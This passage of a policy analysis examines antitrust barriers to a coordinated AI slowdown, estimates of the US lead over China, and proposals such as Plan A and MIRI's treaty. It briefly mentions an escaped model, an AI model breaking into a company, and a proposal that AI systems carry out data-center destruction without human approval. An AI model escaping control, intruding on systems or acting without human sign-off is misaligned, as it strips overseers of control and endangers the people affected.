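The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, given how unusual the industry is, but they could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. AI companies would have to make a similar argument, that competition itself is too dangerous in their industry. They could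 reply that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that.

An early design shows how the legal risk depends on the details. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that outside or internal testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the developer had investigated the danger and put adequate safeguards in place. They described four versions, whose legal risks Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, later assessed:

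| Version | Who checks and enforces it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, with contractual penalties | High; a court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that every developer hires separately | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
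| Legal requirement | A regulator | None from obeying the law |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was close to the best balance between being useful and being something companies might accept. They named ARC Evals as the only organization that could fill the role. It has since become METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI but can't tell one company to stop because of what it finds at the other. A shared auditor would also have to watch for strategic behavior, since a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

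The contract would do most to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because it combines monitoring with penalties. But as Felstead points out, the features that make a pause effective also prove that competitors made an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court, but companies could break it much more easily.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs pay for AI subscriptions and say a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

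The plaintiffs rely on public statements by the companies' leaders. On September 12 Amodei published his call for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals the same day. The complaint also cites the July letter's remark about the pressure not to slow down alone. The main question in the case is whether the companies made a pact, though *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) uses that word in its headline. Competitors who behave alike haven't necessarily agreed to do so, and executives can endorse an essay without committing their companies to anything.

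Even a weak antitrust case could discourage cooperation. A court can award private plaintiffs three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, for example, the companies could owe $600 million. State attorneys general can also sue, and a sympathetic federal administration can't stop them.

### Legal ways to slow down together

The safest way to avoid this problem is for the government to set the limit. A company that slows down because a law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors, even if they all do the same. Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research would therefore be much less of an antitrust problem as a law than as an agreement between companies. Competitors may also lobby jointly for such a law, since the courts generally protect petitions to the government. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept this. The July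 signers made such a petition when they asked Washington for help.

An informal request from the White House would not offer the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support prices, and held that tacit approval from government officials gave them no immunity. If a president privately asked AI companies to slow down and they agreed on how to do it, they could also lack immunity.

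The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance. Under its business review procedure, companies describe what they intend to do, and the department may say that it has no current intention to sue, decline to take a position, or warn that it might sue. This would be useful for shared safety tests or incident reports, which are probably legal anyway, but much less useful for a pause. A favorable response doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state officials, and the department can change its mind.

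More general guidance has the same limits, and companies now have less of it. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements on February 23, 2026, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped the leading AI companies much, because one of their safe zones covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another required at least three independent research efforts outside the group.

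The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under Section 708, a president who finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense can bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must consult the chair of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

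That agreement was meant to get more equipment to hospitals, whereas a pacing agreement would limit what companies develop. To use Section 708 for pacing, a president would have to conclude that unrestrained AI development threatens national defense. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took nearly the opposite view, telling reporters, "We can't pause," because China would not. Section 708 therefore looks like a workable legal tool only if the president wants a slowdown.

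Congress could also create a new exemption. A law on research ventures already guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to many joint projects, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Courts would then no longer treat such pauses as automatically illegal, though the companies might still lose under the rule of reason.

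Another precedent is the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share threat information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

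Such laws could help companies warn each other about an escaped model. They would not clearly allow companies to agree on a slower pace, because that agreement would limit competition, not just share information. A company that told its rivals about a dangerous capability could still face legal risk if the companies then agreed to stop developing it.

### What companies in democracies could agree on

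The second step of Amodei's September plan, after embedded evaluators, is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He thinks they could then gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial position or the US lead in AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported.

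Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. They could both be right, because they may have different activities in mind. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Companies could extend that work to unreleased models with relatively little legal risk if they did not share release dates or other commercial plans. A binding limit on how fast they develop models would carry more legal risk.

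An American antitrust waiver wouldn't settle whether companies elsewhere could legally take part. Alaga and Schuett mention concerns that a pausing agreement could violate European as well as US competition law. An agreement that included the French company Mistral, or that affected customers in Europe, might need approval there too. Adding companies reduces the risk that an outsider will race ahead, but it also means more regulators have to accept the arrangement.

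The Trump administration has shown little interest in granting a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported his concern that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

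People outside the administration also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation, saying the major developers had shown that their incentives were not aligned with safety.

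The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could help the leading companies keep their position and spend less on research. An exemption could reduce that danger by covering only limits approved by a regulator, for a fixed period, and by forbidding discussion of prices or customers. The regulator could also require companies to admit new members on equal terms. But once officials were approving every limit and checking compliance, they would largely be setting the limits themselves. An exemption would then be useful mainly if Congress was willing to permit a slowdown but not order one.

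In September David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that companies were free to slow down voluntarily but should not expect an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit similarly don't object to companies slowing down individually. This reading of the law is defensible, but it leaves companies to act alone, which works worst in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can slow down at its own expense and hope the others follow, but if they agree on terms that would make following worthwhile, they may face an antitrust case.

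## Agreement with China and other countries

Even if Congress ordered American companies to slow down, or allowed them to coordinate a slowdown, Chinese companies could carry on. The July signers asked for an international effort partly for this reason, and they wrote of the pressure on countries as well as companies. IFP adds that harm from automated AI research could cross borders and that Chinese developers may eventually face the same dangers as American ones.

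The usual objection to a slowdown is that it would let China take the lead. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). How long the United States could slow down before China overtook it depends first on the size of its lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

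Recent estimates range from three to eight months. The lowest comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compared China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, with the best closed models, which the public can use but not download.

| Source | Date | Estimated lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | November 2025 | About 6 months | Benchmark comparison of countries by the testing firm Artificial Analysis |
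| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | 4–8 months, but about a year for China to catch up if the US halted | The team's own judgment |
| IFP | August 2026 | About 8 months | Past lag of Chinese and downloadable models |
| Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months | Artificial Analysis benchmark scores |

Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the full lead is probably longer than three months, and the drop from eight months does not prove that China has nearly caught up. Still, three months is the most recent figure, and a five-month difference is large when AI is improving this fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model eight months behind has about a fifth of the frontier's time horizon, while one three months behind has more than half.

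If the United States halted, China could take a year to close a lag of four to eight months, because it now makes much of its progress by copying American models and methods and would have no new ones to copy. The estimate by Lifland and colleagues implies that China would advance at 33–67% of the pace at which American companies made the same progress.

Slowing down uses up a lead less quickly than stopping does. Let L be the lead in months, and let r and c be the American and Chinese rates of progress as shares of the recent American rate. Then

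months until China catches up = L / (c − r)

| Lead | China's pace | If the US stops | If the US goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Same as the recent US pace | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | Two-thirds of it | 12 months | 4 years |
| 3 months | Same as the recent US pace | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | Two-thirds of it | 4.5 months | 18 months |

The four-year figure is too generous, since American companies working at half speed would still produce things to copy. The formula also assumes steady progress, so it would fail if either country's AI research began to speed itself up. But it shows that the China objection is a much stronger argument against a long halt than against a moderate slowdown.

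Lifland and colleagues would have the United States slow down while it has a lead, since it could speed up again if China seemed about to pull ahead. Meanwhile, China might decide to regulate its own companies, since it also wants AI development to be safe, and American officials would gain experience that they could later use in an international agreement. The plan's weakness is that the United States might not know in time that it needs to speed up. A Chinese company could keep its best model secret, as American companies do, and with a lead of only three months, the United States would have little time to notice.

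### How copying ties China's pace to America's

In distillation, a Chinese company trains its own model on a large number of answers collected from an American model. This gives its model abilities that the American company developed through expensive reinforcement learning, but takes a small fraction of the computing power. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. The estimate comes from companies that want the government's help against distillation, so it may be too high.

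Theft would close the gap much faster, and American companies can't yet reliably prevent it. Anyone who stole a model that could automate AI research could immediately use it to develop the next model, and the American company would lose its head start.

A slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill or steal. This is a good answer to the objection about China while Chinese companies are following American ones, but it gets weaker as they approach the frontier and rely more on their own methods.

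IFP would rather lengthen the lead first and use it later. The United States and its allies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese companies have access to about a tenth as much as American companies, far more than Chinese factories could supply. IFP attributes the difference to approved sales of some powerful chips, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model in Raschka's comparison, on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

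IFP estimates that tighter controls could increase the advantage in computing power to more than a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. In the best case, all of IFP's measures together might extend the lead to more than two years. That would allow a much longer slowdown, though chips already in China would stay there.

A longer US lead would also mean that China gains more from an enforced tie and the United States gives up more. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept an agreement partly because it is losing the race, so a tie would be an improvement.

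### Starting at home

Once the lead runs out, only an agreement can keep a slowdown going. Lifland and colleagues would begin with American rules and widen them later. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, had already described a full agreement with China in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July and also known as Plan A. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the strictest of the leading proposals.

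| | Start at home | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | American companies, then China and others | The US and China, then other countries with little say | The US and China, then as many countries as possible |
| What is limited | Compute for research, the age of models used in research, or estimated risk | All training at first, then capability, under a ceiling that rises over time | Large training runs and research leading to superintelligence |
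| What happens to a violator | US penalties for companies; if China races, the US speeds up | The rival destroys its data centers | Sanctions, then other action to disrupt the project |

The domestic approach needs no foreign government's consent, so it could begin soonest. But it might never become international, in which case it would gain no more than the year or so that the United States could manage alone. American regulators would not know how capable Chinese models would become, so they could not be sure how much risk they could avoid without falling behind China. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

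An agreement with China would change how governments enforce the rules more than it would change the rules. Washington can appoint auditors on its own, but under an agreement it would have to choose them jointly with Beijing, and each side would probably demand deeper access to the other's companies. Like IFP, Lifland and colleagues expect that stopping quickly without preparation might mean shutting down most AI chips.

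### Plan A

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, American and Chinese leaders act just before runaway AI progress would have produced superintelligence in 2030, and delay it until 2040. Accounts by Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, and by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Both governments declare their chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and track down the rest.
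2. They move the chips to data centers that the other side's inspectors can visit. For a while the whole world stops training new models, and the data centers run only inference.
3. Training resumes, but companies have to publish their research. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable models can be and raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AI systems to work on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

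Converting data centers to inference means fitting them with equipment that lets them run existing models but not train new ones. Customers would keep their AI services, which makes this much cheaper than shutting the chips down. Inspectors would still have to watch for AI agents doing research.

Other countries would follow the rules as observers, with little power to change them. In return, they would get data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth from AI.

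The plan has a deadline partly because agreements between rivals tend not to last. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and which expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The other reason is that some chips would stay hidden. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret program would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. Such a program might need more than a decade to become dangerous, so the two governments would have to finish the plan before then.

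The plan relies on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction to stop either side from cheating openly. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival government. If one side broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centers.

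### What happens to the stored-up compute

The "dry tinder" is the compute that would pile up during the agreement. Companies would keep building data centers while the rules held back better software. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. So

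speedup = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

If the agreement collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, runaway progress would be 25 times faster than in 2030. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, after four tenfold increases, progress would be 625 times faster than in 2030, and the same process would take about 14 hours.

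The surge would be worse because companies would have to publish new algorithms, including ones the governments considered too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt this. Each government might then be tempted to break the deal first, for fear that another was about to.

Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy data centers would prevent violations, for three reasons. Inspectors might take days to confirm a violation, and runaway progress could be over by then. The violator could defend its data centers, or copy its new models to another site before losing them. And the other government might decide not to carry out the threat.

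The last and hardest problem is that fear of retaliation would discourage the wronged side from destroying the other's data centers, just as it deters nuclear attacks. If China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy. China would also come out relatively weaker. The scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the older chips that both sides keep in storage and China 8%.

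Forethought suggests that AI systems might carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. It would also give AI systems control of weapons, which conflicts with the plan's aim of keeping people in control of AI.

A better option may be to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans toward starting this way because governments could add chips later, but would be very hard to persuade to scrap chips worth trillions of dollars. One drawback is that progress through software might depend on models that reason in ways nobody can read, whereas more chips would let companies run large models whose written reasoning people can follow. Secret projects could also obtain better software through leaks more easily than they could obtain data centers.

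The risk from the stored-up compute depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If runaway progress were almost certain to end in disaster anyway, speeding it up would do little extra harm. If a chip shortage would have prevented runaway progress, the plan could create a new danger. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A overall, but is also concerned that the plan would bring China close to the United States in compute and level with it in algorithms, leaving China in a much stronger position if the deal failed. The China objection is therefore more serious for an agreement that collapses after ten years than for a one-year American slowdown.

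Other critics think the plan is politically incomplete. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how each government could watch and threaten the other, but contains no real procedure for making joint decisions, such as when to raise the ceiling, or for resolving disagreements between Washington and Beijing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could quickly get the companies to comply and commit the country for a decade. He also thinks the plan overlooks how AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state.

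### A treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI's treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. An executive council would govern the treaty. Only the United States and China would sit on it at first, so that they could change the rules quickly, and other powerful countries could join later. The restrictions would end only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over many years.

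A deal between the two leading countries would not be enough. MIRI expects that if they stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, deny chips to those that stayed out, and impose sanctions if necessary. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. MIRI compares this with past interventions to stop violations of arms-control agreements.

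Besides capping training runs, the treaty would require any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, such as those that drive cars.

The treaty would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, because better methods would make the 16-chip limit less effective. At MIRI's figure of a threefold improvement each year, 16 chips could do five years from now what almost 3,900 do today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

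Enforcing a research ban would be difficult, though MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Governments could manage to watch that many people today, but a secret project that used automated research would need far fewer.

The treaty could fail because of a secret project, a country that refused to join, or a member that left. Existing chips would stay in use, so a departing member could quickly restart dangerous training. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but it would take away the useful AI that the treaty tries to preserve. Plan A's problem of stored-up compute would be milder under MIRI's design, because the ban on research would keep unused algorithms from accumulating.

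MIRI acknowledges that no government is ready to sign, that the treaty would give up America's lead, and that it could help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. It proposes reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms-control agreements have often done.

### What governments have discussed

The United States and China have begun something close to those early stages. They held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington soon afterwards. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents.

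The presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up that line. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House uses the term "super intelligence".

On November 10, a week before the presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

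Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident line, which incidents would count, or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese company in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the Chinese government would need to know quickly that the US government had not ordered it.

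Chinese officials support cooperation in general terms. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called in November for countries to work together on governing AI. Such cooperation is much easier to support than a limit on China's own companies. Friedman notes that official policy combines support for international AI safety with strong commitments to sovereignty, a right to development and homegrown technology. Some Chinese and American companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but those promises did not include a shared limit on the speed of AI development.

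IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write matching guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification technology each would accept. Neither step would commit anyone to slowing down, so both could start while Trump still opposed new limits. IFP also wants countries with national AI institutes, including China, to develop common methods. American and Chinese companies both run many of their chips in other countries, so a verification system would have to cover those countries too.

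### Democracies first, or everyone

The third step of Amodei's September plan is global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to work with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He does not require the earlier steps to be finished first. But he gives no terms for an agreement, and he allows that the attempt might fail.

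His June essay had put more weight on a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and restrict their adversaries' access. Ryan (2026) argued in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that this approach was too narrow, because an engineered virus or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to the countries where the danger is, and those countries may not trust each other. Ryan cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent because the treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends.

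Ryan also argues for starting to design verification early, because in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, ending about a decade of negotiations. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin a process for frontier AI. Developing countries would help write the standards, since many have weak cyber defenses and health systems that an outbreak could overwhelm.

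Amodei's third step partly addresses this criticism by including authoritarian governments. Ryan's point about legitimacy applies just as much to Plan A and MIRI's treaty, which would let the United States and China write most of the rules for everyone else. One practical reason to start with those two countries is that they have most of the leading developers and could agree faster than the whole General Assembly. But they would soon need other countries to help find hidden chips and keep a third developer from taking the lead.
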